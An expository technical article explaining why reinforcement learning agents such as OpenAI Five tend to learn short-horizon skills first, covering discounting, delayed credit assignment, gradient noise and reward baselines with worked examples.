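# Why reinforcement learning tends to acquire short-horizon skills first: discounting, delayed credit and gradient noise

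## The claim and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numerical scores for the results, and an algorithm adjusts it so that well-scored actions become more likely. Some scores arrive much sooner than others. In the video game Dota 2, a player who lands the killing blow on a weak unit (a "last hit") collects gold within a second. A player who gives up that gold to help teammates take control of part of the map may see the benefit only minutes later. OpenAI (2018) described this trade-off when it announced OpenAI Five, the system it trained to play the game, noting that heroes who group up to attack enemy towers lose time they could have spent gathering gold.

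The claim to be tested has two parts, that reinforcement learning tends to produce short-horizon skills earlier and that it does so because their consequences come soon. An agent might well learn last hits before map control because last hits are easier, or because it gets to practise them far more often. In that case, finding the expected order would be little evidence that delay is the cause.

If reinforcement learning acquires skills with near consequences first, any system rewarded for winning may spend a good part of its training beating opponents through fast, precise execution while its strategy is still poor. An observer could not tell from the win rate alone whether the system was relying on execution or strategy.

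Some of the evidence comes from Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Towers guard the way, and weak computer-controlled units called creeps march steadily from each base towards the other. Killing creeps earns gold, which buys items that make a hero stronger. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical game at about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or once every 0.133 seconds, making roughly 20,000 decisions per game. For comparison, the paper gives about 80 moves for a game of chess and 150 for Go.

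### From reward to policy gradient

A reward is the number that the agent receives after a step. OpenAI Five received 5 for a win, but it also received many smaller rewards along the way. A last hit was worth about 0.4 in total to the hero who made it. A destroyed tower was worth between 2.25 and 4.5, depending on its position, to every hero on the team, and two-thirds of that sum arrived gradually as the tower lost health. (These are the basic amounts. The training system then adjusted them for the stage of the game and for what the enemy team had earned.)

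The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, usually with later rewards weighted less. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability based on what the agent observes. In OpenAI Five, the policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changed them to increase the expected return.

To do that, the algorithm needs some standard for a good return. A high return after an action is weak evidence for the action if the team was already far ahead, since even a blunder may then come before a win. A value function, or critic, supplies the standard. It is a learned prediction of the return from a given situation, assuming that the agent carries on with its present policy. An introductory tutorial, OpenAI's *Part 1*, writes this value as V(s), for a situation s, and writes Q(s, a) for the expected return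 if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action turned out better than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 2.4, the heroes leave their gold to attack a tower, and the return is 3.0. The estimated advantage of leaving is +0.6, so the agent should make this choice a little more often.

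The policy gradient turns this into a change of parameters. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give several equivalent versions, of which the one with the advantage is the most useful here:

g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

It is easiest to read from the right:

- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy π gave to the action aₜ, which the agent took in situation sₜ at step t.
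- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It has one entry for each parameter, showing how fast the log-probability would rise if that parameter rose. Moving the parameters in this direction makes the action more likely.
- A(sₜ, aₜ) is the advantage. It sets the size of the push and its sign, so that a negative advantage makes the action less likely.
- Σₜ adds up the pushes from every step of a game.
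- E takes the average over all the games that the policy might produce, since both the agent's choices and the game involve chance.
- g is the result, the direction in which to change the parameters.

The logarithm corrects for the agent sampling its likely actions more often than its unlikely ones, because the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself. Without this division, an action would become more likely merely because it was already common.

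OpenAI Five learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, a refinement of this rule. The true advantage is unknown in practice, so the algorithm has to estimate it from a finite number of games. Much of the argument about delay concerns errors in those estimates.

The advantage is also the only term in the formula that can distinguish the decision that won the game from the rest of the 20,000. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called temporal credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

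Schulman and colleagues also define a response function, χ(l), that shows when an action's consequences arrive. It is the expected reward l steps after an action, minus the reward expected at that same step without knowing which action the agent took. For a last hit, χ has a large spike within the first few steps and a long, low tail, because the gold buys items that help later. For leaving the creeps to take map control, χ is negative at first, while the hero forgoes gold, and turns positive perhaps thousands of steps later. A short-horizon skill is skill at choices whose χ lies mostly at small l.

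### Discount factor, horizon and half-life

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which the algorithm multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. A reward that arrives k steps after an action counts γᵏ times its face value, and the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward. Values of γ used in practice sit so close to 1 that they are hard to compare by eye, so it helps to convert them into time. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the number of full-weight steps that the whole discounted future amounts to. Berner and colleagues multiply this by the length of a step, T, to obtain the horizon:

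H = T / (1 − γ)

With Dota 2's step of 0.133 seconds, γ = 0.998 gives a horizon H of 500 steps, or about 67 seconds. The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to half. For γ close to 1 it is about 0.69 × H, which here is 46 seconds.

The two measures are easy to confuse. OpenAI used half-lives in its 2018 announcement and horizons in the later paper, so the same setting can appear as 46 seconds in one and 67 seconds in the other. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. A reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward three horizons away keeps about 5%.

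OpenAI's tutorial gives two reasons to discount rewards. The intuitive one is that cash now is better than cash later, and the mathematical one is that an endless sum of rewards may otherwise have no finite value. Neither reason applies much to Dota 2, because the game ends and a win after 50 minutes is as good as a win after 20. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) distinguishes between treating the discount as part of the task, where the designers want to maximize the discounted sum, and using it only to help training, where they want to maximize the undiscounted total.

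The second view is the natural one for a system meant to win, and Schulman and colleagues adopt it. They treat γ as a way to reduce variance, the random spread of the gradient estimates, while introducing some bias, a systematic error in what the algorithm is estimating. Discounting is also optional. According to Wolfe's online overview of reinforcement learning for language models, developers in that field often set γ to 1, which turns discounting off, mainly because the reward is for a whole answer and not for its individual steps.

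### What the claim does not say

A skill is short-horizon if its consequences arrive soon, and mechanical if it depends on fast, precise execution. Last-hitting is both, which is probably why people confuse the two. Deciding whether a badly wounded hero should risk one more attack is short-horizon, since the result is usually known within seconds, but it depends on judgement. Berner and colleagues thought OpenAI Five was especially good at it. Creep blocking is mechanical but has a longer horizon. A hero moves precisely in front of friendly creeps to slow them down, and the benefit (a fight closer to the hero's own tower) comes only when the creeps meet the enemy. OpenAI at first gave its one-against-one agent a special reward for creep blocking, then found that a two-against-two agent, left to train while a team member was on holiday, had learned it without one.

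Some mechanical abilities are not learned skills. The final OpenAI Five reacted to new events in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with roughly 250 for a typical human visual reaction, but that speed resulted from how often the engineers let the program observe and act. They also let it time an action to a particular frame, but it never learned to use this ability, and acting at the start of each four-frame interval worked better. In June 2018, when its choice of objectives already resembled professional play, a professional commentator put its last-hitting at around the median for human players. These results suggest that training does not simply favour whatever is quick and precise.

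Delay is also different from rarity. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confounds delayed rewards with sparse ones. An action may have frequent, reliable effects that all arrive late. In other cases the effects arrive promptly, but very few actions, in very few situations, change the outcome. The reward for winning a game of Dota 2 is both late and rare, so it is a poor test of either alone.

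Teleporting shows how hard it is to separate the effects of delay and rarity. Heroes teleport across the map for strategic reasons, so the payoff tends to come late, but they also teleport much less often than they cast combat spells. The designers of OpenAI Five expected the learning signal for choosing teleport targets to be "drowned out" if one network output handled both teleports and combat spells, so they gave teleporting its own output. Their concern was that teleports are rare, not that the payoff is delayed. Slow learning of good teleports would not, by itself, have shown which was the cause.

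An extreme case of rarity is an action that the agent never tries. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of an agent that must pick up a key, open a door with it and reach a reward behind the door. Until the agent completes the whole sequence by chance, there is no success to assign credit for, and the problem is exploration. If it has succeeded several times and still does not learn to pick up the key, the problem is more likely credit assignment. They consider it an open question how many successes should be enough.

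Finally, the distinction between variance and bias helps separate skills that are learned late from skills that are never learned. If the gradient for a long-range choice is noisy but points the right way on average, more games will eventually bring out the signal. If discounting has shrunk the distant payoff so far that the average gradient favours the nearby gold, more games only reinforce the wrong choice. Schulman and colleagues write that high variance requires more samples, whereas bias can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. A skill blocked by bias requires a change to the training, such as raising γ partway through, as OpenAI did, because more games alone would not produce it.

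### The explanations on offer

Several explanations could account for short-horizon skills coming first, and they can all be true at once. In the discounting explanation, training gives distant payoffs too little weight, so the agent has less reason to pursue them. In the noise explanation, the weight may be fair, but so much else happens between an action and its distant effect that detecting the effect takes many more episodes. In the value-function explanation, the critic starts out untrained and has to learn to predict distant rewards before it can help credit the actions that lead to them.

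The remaining explanation is that long-range plans come late for reasons other than delayed reward. They may be more complicated, the agent may seldom get to practise them, or they may be worth little until the agent can already fight and gather gold. An agent would then learn them late even if every reward arrived immediately.

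## The discounting explanation: delayed payoffs count for less

An agent that learned without noise, from unlimited games and with a perfect critic, could still neglect map control. Its task is to maximize the discounted return, and a reward that arrives k steps after a decision adds only γᵏ times its undiscounted value to that sum. On this view, the agent plays for the short term because its designers chose an objective that gives most of the weight to early rewards, not because its learning failed.

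The same factor carries over into the policy gradient. Schulman and colleagues' response function, χ(l), gives the change in expected reward l steps after an action, and the discounted advantage is its weighted sum:

A(s, a) = χ(0) + γχ(1) + γ²χ(2) + γ³χ(3) + …

An effect at delay k contributes γᵏχ(k) to the average update to the action's probability, and averaging over more games does not remove the discount factor γᵏ.

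### A last hit against a tower

OpenAI Five's rewards show how much discounting can matter. A last hit earned about 0.4 almost immediately, and an outer tower earned 2.25. Suppose a hero leaves the creeps to join teammates, and that decision causes the tower to fall five minutes (about 2,250 steps) later. For γ close to 1, a reward d seconds away has a weight of about e^(−d/H), where H is the horizon in seconds. Berner and colleagues raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training, and trained a second agent from scratch with an initial horizon of 180 seconds.

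| Horizon | γ | Weight after five minutes | Tower's present worth | Last hit's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.9978 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 180 s | 0.9993 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| 840 s | 0.9998 | 0.70 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

At the shortest horizon, a last hit is worth 26 times as much as the tower. At 180 seconds the two are worth about the same, and at 840 seconds the tower is worth almost four last hits.

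The reward for winning is discounted even more. At the start of a 45-minute game, the 5 points for a win have a present value of about 0.2 at the longest horizon, or half the reward for a last hit. At the shortest horizon, their present value is about 10⁻¹⁹.

Even with a 60-second horizon, an agent could learn to finish off towers. If a hero is already attacking a tower ten seconds before it falls, the reward keeps 85% of its weight. But the agent would have almost no reason to learn the earlier preparation.

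The calculation simplifies the real reward by treating the tower as a lump sum. Most of the reward arrived gradually, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

Second, it leaves out an adjustment for game time. Heroes grow so much stronger during a game that late rewards would otherwise dominate training. To prevent this, Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. The reward for a tower that falls five minutes later therefore shrinks by another 23%. For a fixed reward like the tower's, the adjustment acts as a second discount with a horizon of about 20 minutes, and it lowers the table's 1.6 to 1.2.

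The third simplification, team sharing, matters most. A setting called team spirit mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average. Full sharing cuts the reward a hero receives for making a last hit from 0.4 to 0.08. The tower still brings each hero 2.25, because every hero on the team earns that reward. Full sharing therefore makes the tower five times as attractive relative to the last hit, with no change in γ. OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 in the same training run in which it lengthened the horizon, so either change could have caused a shift towards team objectives.

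### When near and far rewards conflict

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of X after k steps, but not both, and nothing else differs. The later reward is the better choice under the objective only if

γᵏ · X > 1, which means γ > X^(−1/k)

Taking logarithms turns this into a condition on the horizon. For γ close to 1 and a delay of d seconds, it is

H > d / ln X

For the tower, X is 2.25 divided by 0.4, or about 5.6, and d is 300 seconds, so the horizon must exceed 174 seconds. With full team sharing, X is about 28, and a horizon of 90 seconds is enough.

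The horizon needed to favor the tower rises quickly with the number of last hits missed. If leaving the creeps means missing three last hits instead of one, the horizon must be about eight minutes (ignoring team sharing and the short delays between the hits). At five last hits it must be 42 minutes, and at six no horizon is long enough, because the tower is then worth less than the gold from the last hits even without discounting.

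Below the threshold, an agent that stays with the creeps is making no mistake by the standard it was given.

An example in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) involves no learning. A planner that knows all the rules starts at one end of a row of six positions, with the goal at the other end. Staying put has a cost of 1 per step forever, while the five steps to the goal have costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Without discounting, the planner should walk to the goal, because the walk has a total cost of 15 and staying has an infinite cost. With a discount factor γ, staying forever has a total cost of only 1/(1 − γ). For any γ below about 0.916, this is less than the discounted cost of the walk, so the optimal plan never reaches the goal.

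*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses a choice between +1 immediately and +2 after five steps. With X = 2 and k = 5, the formula puts the threshold for γ at about 0.87. In *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent settles for an inferior loop around a printer whenever γ is below 3^(−1/5), or about 0.80, which is the same formula with X = 3.

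Trained systems show this bias too. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) describes an agent that builds formulas piece by piece to predict stock returns. Ending a formula early brings the reward sooner, so any γ below 1 favours short formulas over better ones. Of the five values tested, from 0.5 to 1, a γ of 1 worked best for both standard Proximal Policy Optimization and the paper's own method.

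*Learning to Explore* (2026) reports a similar experiment with language-model agents, using a training method that rewards them for gathering information before they commit to an answer. At low γ that reward nearly vanished, and training reverted to ordinary pursuit of the goal. As γ rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the agents took more steps in every environment, and near 1 they explored too much.

A higher γ can be worse even for the designers' purposes. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a branch with successive rewards of 0, 50 and −50, which has a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². An agent that could instead take an immediate reward of 5 would choose this branch only if γ were between about 0.11 and 0.89. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

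van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task in which the agent has 12 steps to collect objects. With a high γ it goes for the large object first and runs out of time, while with a low γ it starts with the small one nearby and collects everything. They conclude that the best γ depends on the task and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

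### How close to 1 is close enough?

In any problem with finitely many situations and actions, discounting stops distorting the choice of policy once γ is close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every such problem has at least one policy that maximizes the discounted return for every γ above some value less than 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal, and it also earns the highest possible average reward per step in the long run.

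*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. For a fixed policy, the discounted return from a given situation is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it can cross zero only finitely often unless it is zero everywhere. It is enough to compare policies that always take the same action in the same situation, and there are finitely many of these, so one of the crossings must be the last before γ = 1. Between that crossing and 1, the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

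Grand-Clément and Petrik show a stronger result. When γ is above a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor, every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell-optimal. Anyone who chooses such a γ can therefore use any optimal solution to the discounted problem.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the range of γ below that value splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. The choice between 1 now and X later is the simplest case, with two segments. So when designers lengthen a horizon gradually, the best policy under their objective changes in jumps, although a neural network in training may take some time to learn each new policy.

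But the required γ can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites constructions with n situations and random transitions in which the required horizon is on the order of 2^(n/3) steps. With 60 situations, that is about a million steps. These are constructed worst cases, and nothing suggests that Dota 2 is one of them, but they rule out any single value of γ that is safe for every task of a given size.

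Longer horizons also require more computation. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the computation needed by some methods that have to learn the rules from experience grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Lengthening the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds would multiply that computation by more than 2,700, although such a formula is a poor guide to how much computation it actually takes to train a large neural network.

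Naik and colleagues see two practical obstacles. The critical value of γ depends on how long actions take to have their effects, and designers usually do not know this in advance. Most algorithms that learn discounted values also become less stable as γ approaches 1.

### Is it the objective that is short-sighted?

Naik and colleagues also argue, more radically, that there may be no best policy for a neural network of limited size to find in continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as routing internet traffic. This changes what the discounting explanation should claim. In these tasks, a policy usually counts as optimal if its discounted return is at least as high as any other policy's from every situation. The network may not be able to represent such a policy, and among the policies it can represent, one will often be better in some situations and worse in others.

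One way to rank them is to average each policy's discounted return over the situations that it actually visits. The result is surprising:

average discounted return = average reward per step / (1 − γ)

Each reward enters this average once for every earlier step, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every reward, including one that follows long preparation. The value of γ therefore does not affect which policy has the highest average.

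The short-sightedness arises because algorithms improve a policy by scoring each action on the discounted return that follows it, without counting how the action changes the situations the agent will face beyond the horizon. Naik and colleagues write that for algorithms that improve choices in this local way, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

Dota 2 has a clear end, and they accept that the total reward over an episode is then a natural objective, though they also think that tasks with extremely long episodes are "episodic in name only". Whether discounting is part of the objective or only part of the algorithm makes little difference to the order in which skills appear. A training algorithm that uses discounted advantages gives an effect k steps later only γᵏ of its weight, whatever its designers believe the objective to be.

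### When near and far rewards agree

Many long-range skills require an agent to give up little. For example, a hero may have two equally safe routes across the map, one of which leaves the team better placed to take a tower five minutes later. The better route still has the higher value after discounting, but discounting can make the agent slower to learn to take it.

Suppose taking the better route brings an extra reward R after k steps and costs nothing. If the agent takes it with probability p, and one adjustable parameter sets the log-odds of doing so, the average gradient for that parameter is

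p(1 − p) · γᵏ · R

This is positive for every γ above 0, so training moves in the right direction. But the number of updates needed to raise p from one level to another is proportional to 1/(γᵏR). With the tower as the reward and a 60-second horizon, learning the route would take 26 times as many updates as learning a last hit. At 180 seconds the two would take about the same number, and at 840 seconds the route would take only a quarter as many.

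The discounting explanation can therefore be tested. With an 840-second horizon, it no longer predicts that an agent will learn last hits before well-prepared attacks on towers. If an agent trained with a horizon that long from the start still learned last hits first, there would have to be another cause.

The calculation assumes that the choice has its own parameter and that updates are proportional to the gradient. OpenAI Five used Adam, which scales each parameter's updates by the typical size of its gradients, so a weak signal might do little to slow the learning of a skill with its own parameters. In a single large network, however, skills share parameters, and strong signals can outweigh a weak one.

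van Seijen and colleagues tested a case without conflict. Their agent moves along a chain of 50 positions with a reward at each end, and going left is the best choice everywhere for every γ. They removed exploration as a factor by updating every action in every position in turn. If discounting did no more than shrink the distant signal, a low γ should only have slowed the agent down.

The agent succeeded at every γ when it stored a separate value for each action in each position. When neighbouring positions shared parameters, it failed below a threshold γ, and wider sharing raised that threshold. It still failed there after 100,000 sweeps through the chain, even though the shared parameters could represent the correct values exactly.

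Two tests count against the usual explanation, which is that discounting shrinks the action gap (the difference in value between the best action and the next best) until the agent can no longer detect it. If that were the cause, multiplying all the rewards by 100 should have helped, but it made no significant difference. Adding 100 to every value made the gaps much smaller in relative terms, and this made no significant difference either.

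van Seijen and colleagues blame the unevenness of the gaps across positions instead. At γ = 0.8, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.0014% of its weight, so the gaps near the reward can be tens of thousands of times larger than those far from it. Training to minimize squared error may spread similar errors over all positions. An error that is harmless close to the reward then swamps the choice farther away. They regard this last step as a possible explanation that needs more experiments.

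To test the main idea, they had the agent learn logarithms of values, which turns enormous ratios between gaps into modest differences. The agent could then learn the chain at low discount factors too. They also applied the method to DQN, a standard algorithm for learning Atari games. Across six games, ordinary DQN did best with γ at 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, while the logarithmic version did best at 0.96, or 25 steps. Much lower discount factors, such as 0.5, still did not help.

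The result may not fully carry over to OpenAI Five, because DQN chooses actions by comparing learned values, whereas OpenAI Five adjusted action probabilities directly. But it suggests that discounting can do lasting damage even when rewards don't conflict, if one network has to learn near and far choices together.

### Why practitioners discount anyway

Van Seijen and colleagues say that the real goal is often an undiscounted total, such as a game score. Even then, a γ below 1 has advantages. It keeps endless sums finite, and it makes the standard value update a contraction, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated updates are certain to converge.

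*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that, in practice, neural-network agents generally perform more stably with a lower γ, even when the objective has no discounting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts the settings of a search algorithm while it runs, a larger γ helped the agent plan far ahead but made learning less stable.

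Discounting can also prevent an agent from reading too much into limited data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of a situation, V(s), towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the next situation, V(s′). Let γₑ be the discount factor that the designers really care about and γ a lower one used in training. The correction that the algorithm makes can then be rewritten as

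r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s) ]

The first three terms in the brackets are the correction for the higher discount factor, with the rewards scaled up slightly. The last term pulls every value towards zero, more strongly as γ falls. This kind of penalty is a form of regularization. It introduces bias, but it also stops the algorithm from relying on extreme estimates based on a few lucky or unlucky outcomes.

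Amit and colleagues first tried this on small random grid worlds. When data were scarce, training with a lower γ gave better estimates of the values at γₑ = 0.99. They then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored them on total undiscounted reward. With all 200,000 steps, a γ around 0.99 worked best. With fewer steps, a lower γ generally did better, although results varied widely between tasks.

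If the best γ rises with the amount of data, a designer who cares only about the long run may still have good reason to start with a short horizon. The agent would then learn short-horizon skills first partly because the designer set up training that way. OpenAI Five trained on millions of steps at a time, so it hardly lacked data overall, but even that many steps may contain few clear examples of a choice whose benefit came minutes later.

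Policy-gradient methods discount future rewards mainly to reduce noise in the gradient estimates. *Variance Reduction for Evolutionary Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (Tang, Choromanski and Kucukelbir, 2020) describes the usual practice as training with γ below 1 and then evaluating the agent on the undiscounted return, because gradient estimates for the undiscounted objective vary too much to be usable.

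## The noise explanation: delayed effects are harder to detect

Undiscounted gradient estimates vary so much because the return that follows an action contains far more than the action's own consequences. When a Dota 2 hero leaves the creeps to prepare an attack on a tower, the rewards of the next five minutes also depend on some 2,250 later decisions by that hero, on the decisions of nine other players and on chance. If the tower falls, the return is higher, but a lucky fight two minutes later could have raised it just as much. (Sharing rewards within a team adds the teammates' luck to a hero's return, which is why OpenAI kept team spirit low early in training.)

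A last hit brings in its gold before much else has happened. But an algorithm that adds up every reward until the end of the game doesn't benefit from this, because it also credits the last hit with everything else the hero earns in the rest of the game. So whether delayed effects are harder to detect depends on how the algorithm reduces noise.

### How many samples an effect needs

Take one parameter of the policy. Each time the agent makes the relevant choice, the algorithm gets one estimate of that parameter's gradient. Let μ be the average of these estimates and σ their standard deviation, the typical size of the random error. The signal-to-noise ratio is μ/σ. Averaging n independent estimates leaves μ unchanged and divides the error by √n, so the ratio for the average is √n · μ/σ. It reaches 1 when

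n = (σ/μ)² = 1/(signal-to-noise ratio)²

Halving the ratio for a single sample therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. If the errors follow a bell curve, an averaged estimate with a ratio of 1 has the right sign about 84% of the time. Raising its ratio to 2 increases this to about 98% but takes four times as many samples. Requiring a higher ratio from the averaged estimate multiplies the number of samples by the same factor for every skill, so it doesn't affect how two skills compare.

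### A game of 200 coin flips

We can calculate these numbers exactly in a small invented game that lasts 100 steps. At each step, the agent makes two yes-or-no choices, which don't affect each other. A yes to the fast choice earns 1 point immediately, and a yes to the slow choice earns 1 point at the end of the game. The agent starts by saying yes to each with probability ½. Every choice has its own parameter, which sets the log-odds of a yes, and the algorithm subtracts the mean return before each update.

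With γ = 1, the return from step 50 contains the fast points from the 51 choices in steps 50 to 100. It also contains the slow points from all 100 steps, because the game awards them together at the end. That makes 151 coin flips, each with a variance of ¼, so the return has a variance of 37.75.

For a log-odds parameter at 50/50, ∇ log π is +½ after a yes and −½ after a no. One gradient estimate is this ±½ multiplied by the return minus its mean. The calculation is the same for both choices:

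- The average estimate is ¼ × 1 = 0.25, because a yes adds 1 point to the return.
- The variance is ¼ × 37.75 − 0.25² = 9.375, which gives a standard deviation of 3.06.
- The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25/3.06, or about 0.08.
- The number of samples needed is 9.375/0.25² = 150.

That 150 is the number of other coin flips in the return. For the fast choice, they are 50 later fast choices and 100 slow ones. For the slow choice, they are 51 fast choices and 99 other slow ones. The total is the same, so the slow choice's 50-step delay adds no noise.

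With γ at 0.9, a horizon of 10 steps, the fast choice at step 50 keeps its full weight, while the weights of later fast choices shrink quickly. The variance from those later choices adds up to 0.81 + 0.81² + 0.81³ + …, or about 4.3 times the variance of one coin flip. The slow points, 50 steps away, have a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, and add almost no noise. The fast choice therefore needs only about 4 samples.

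The slow choice has also lost nearly all its signal, because its point now counts for 0.005. Most of its noise comes from the fast choices around step 50, which have kept their weight and together contribute as much as about 5.3 flips. Dividing 5.3 by the square of 0.9⁵⁰ gives about 200,000 samples.

| γ | Horizon | Samples for the fast choice | Samples for the slow choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 150 | 150 |
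| 0.99 | 100 steps | 68 | 187 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 10 | 1,800 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 4 | 200,000 |

Mild discounting is a good tradeoff here. At γ = 0.99, learning the fast choice takes fewer than half as many samples as it does without discounting, and learning the slow choice takes only a quarter more. Stronger discounting further reduces the number of samples needed for the fast choice but increases the number needed for the slow one.

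So the slow choice in this game is at a disadvantage because a method of noise reduction works only for near effects, not because of the delay itself. Conflicting goals are not the cause either, since saying yes to everything is the best policy at every γ above 0. Multiplying all the rewards by 100, or using an optimizer such as Adam that enlarges weak gradients, would not help because either change would magnify the noise along with the signal.

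But the figure of 200,000 applies only at the start of training. Suppose the agent learns to say yes to every fast choice. Those choices no longer vary, so subtracting the mean return removes their effect. The remaining noise comes from the 99 other slow choices, and the slow choice at step 50 needs only 99 samples, even with γ still at 0.9. If the agent says yes to the fast choices only 99% of the time, it needs about 8,000. In both cases, the agent would learn the fast skills first and the slow ones afterwards, without anyone lengthening the horizon.

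The game makes slow choices easier to learn in one respect, because their reward is certain. In Dota 2, by contrast, a well-prepared attack may fail if a teammate dies on the way. If later events cancelled the slow point at step 50 half the time, its average effect would halve, and detecting it at γ = 1 would take about 600 samples instead of 150. A longer delay leaves more time for such events, so delay can weaken the signal itself.

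The game also awards all the slow points in one total at the end. An algorithm given the exact time each effect arrives could detect the fast choice's effect from that choice's own reward in a single sample. Detecting the slow choice's effect from the final total would still take 99 samples, because 100 choices contribute to it. If each slow point arrived separately, 50 steps after its choice, one sample would be enough. The reward for winning a game combines the effects of far more decisions.

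### How noise grows with the horizon

Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, studied this trade-off for an agent in a continuing task that tries to maximize its average reward per step. Their algorithm, GPOMDP, keeps a running record, z, of the parameter changes that would have made recent actions more likely. After each action it updates the record:

z ← βz + ∇ log π(a)

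It then multiplies each new reward by z and averages the products over a long run. The factor β acts as a discount factor, like γ, because an action taken k steps earlier gets credit for the new reward with weight βᵏ. As β approaches 1, the long-run average approaches the true gradient.

Below 1, the estimate has a bias proportional to τ(1 − β) and a variance proportional to 1/(1 − β)². Here τ is the mixing time, roughly how long the system takes to forget where it started. In terms of a horizon of 1/(1 − β) steps, the bias falls in proportion to the horizon and the variance grows with its square. Baxter and Bartlett credit the proof of the variance result to a separate paper of theirs. They assume that:

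- The task has finitely many situations.
- The agent visits these situations in the same long-run proportions wherever it starts.
- The rewards and the entries of ∇ log π stay within fixed limits.

An agent can use a short horizon with little bias when the effects of its actions fade quickly. In Dota 2 they fade slowly, because a destroyed tower stays destroyed. If variance grew with the square of the horizon, lengthening the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds would multiply the variance by 196. OpenAI Five played games that end, and its critic removed some of the noise, so the real increase may have been quite different.

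Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, tested the theory on a system with only three states, one of which gives a reward. They calculated the true gradient exactly and compared it with estimates from 500 independent runs. Larger values of β gave less bias and more variance, as predicted. But the starting state stopped affecting the system so quickly that even β = 0 gave practically the right direction, with an error of 7.7% in the gradient. With β = 0, the agent reliably found the best policy in about 100 steps.

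In a harder task, an agent pushed a puck across a flat surface towards a target. The reward at each step was minus the puck's distance from the target. Maximising the immediate reward makes the puck overshoot. Baxter and colleagues chose β = 0.95 and used a million steps of experience for each main gradient estimate.

Much of the quadratic growth in variance with horizon length comes from the average reward. If an agent earns about 1 point per step whatever it does, its return over a horizon of H steps is about H. Multiplying this return by a random ±½ produces errors proportional to H, and so a variance proportional to H², even if the rewards never vary.

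Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the rewards removes this kind of noise. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that it adds no bias. ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's possible actions, and so does any constant multiple of it. They also show that the variance-minimizing constant approaches the long-run average reward as γ approaches 1. Their conditions are similar to Baxter and Bartlett's, and the result covers only baselines that are the same in every situation.

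On the same three-state system, the baseline made little difference with γ = 0.4. With γ = 0.99, noise badly degraded the estimates made without the baseline, while those made with it became only moderately noisier. The best constant baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and almost equal to the average at γ = 0.99.

In the coin-flip game, the mean return from step 50 is 75.5 points when γ = 1. If the algorithm didn't subtract this mean, each choice would need about 23,000 samples instead of 150. The reduction is the same for the fast and slow choices, so a baseline reduces noise without favouring near effects. A learned value function can reduce noise further by predicting a different return for each situation.

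If the mean is subtracted and the remaining noise is independent from step to step, variance grows only in proportion to the horizon. Doubling the horizon then doubles the number of samples needed to detect a near effect, rather than quadrupling it.
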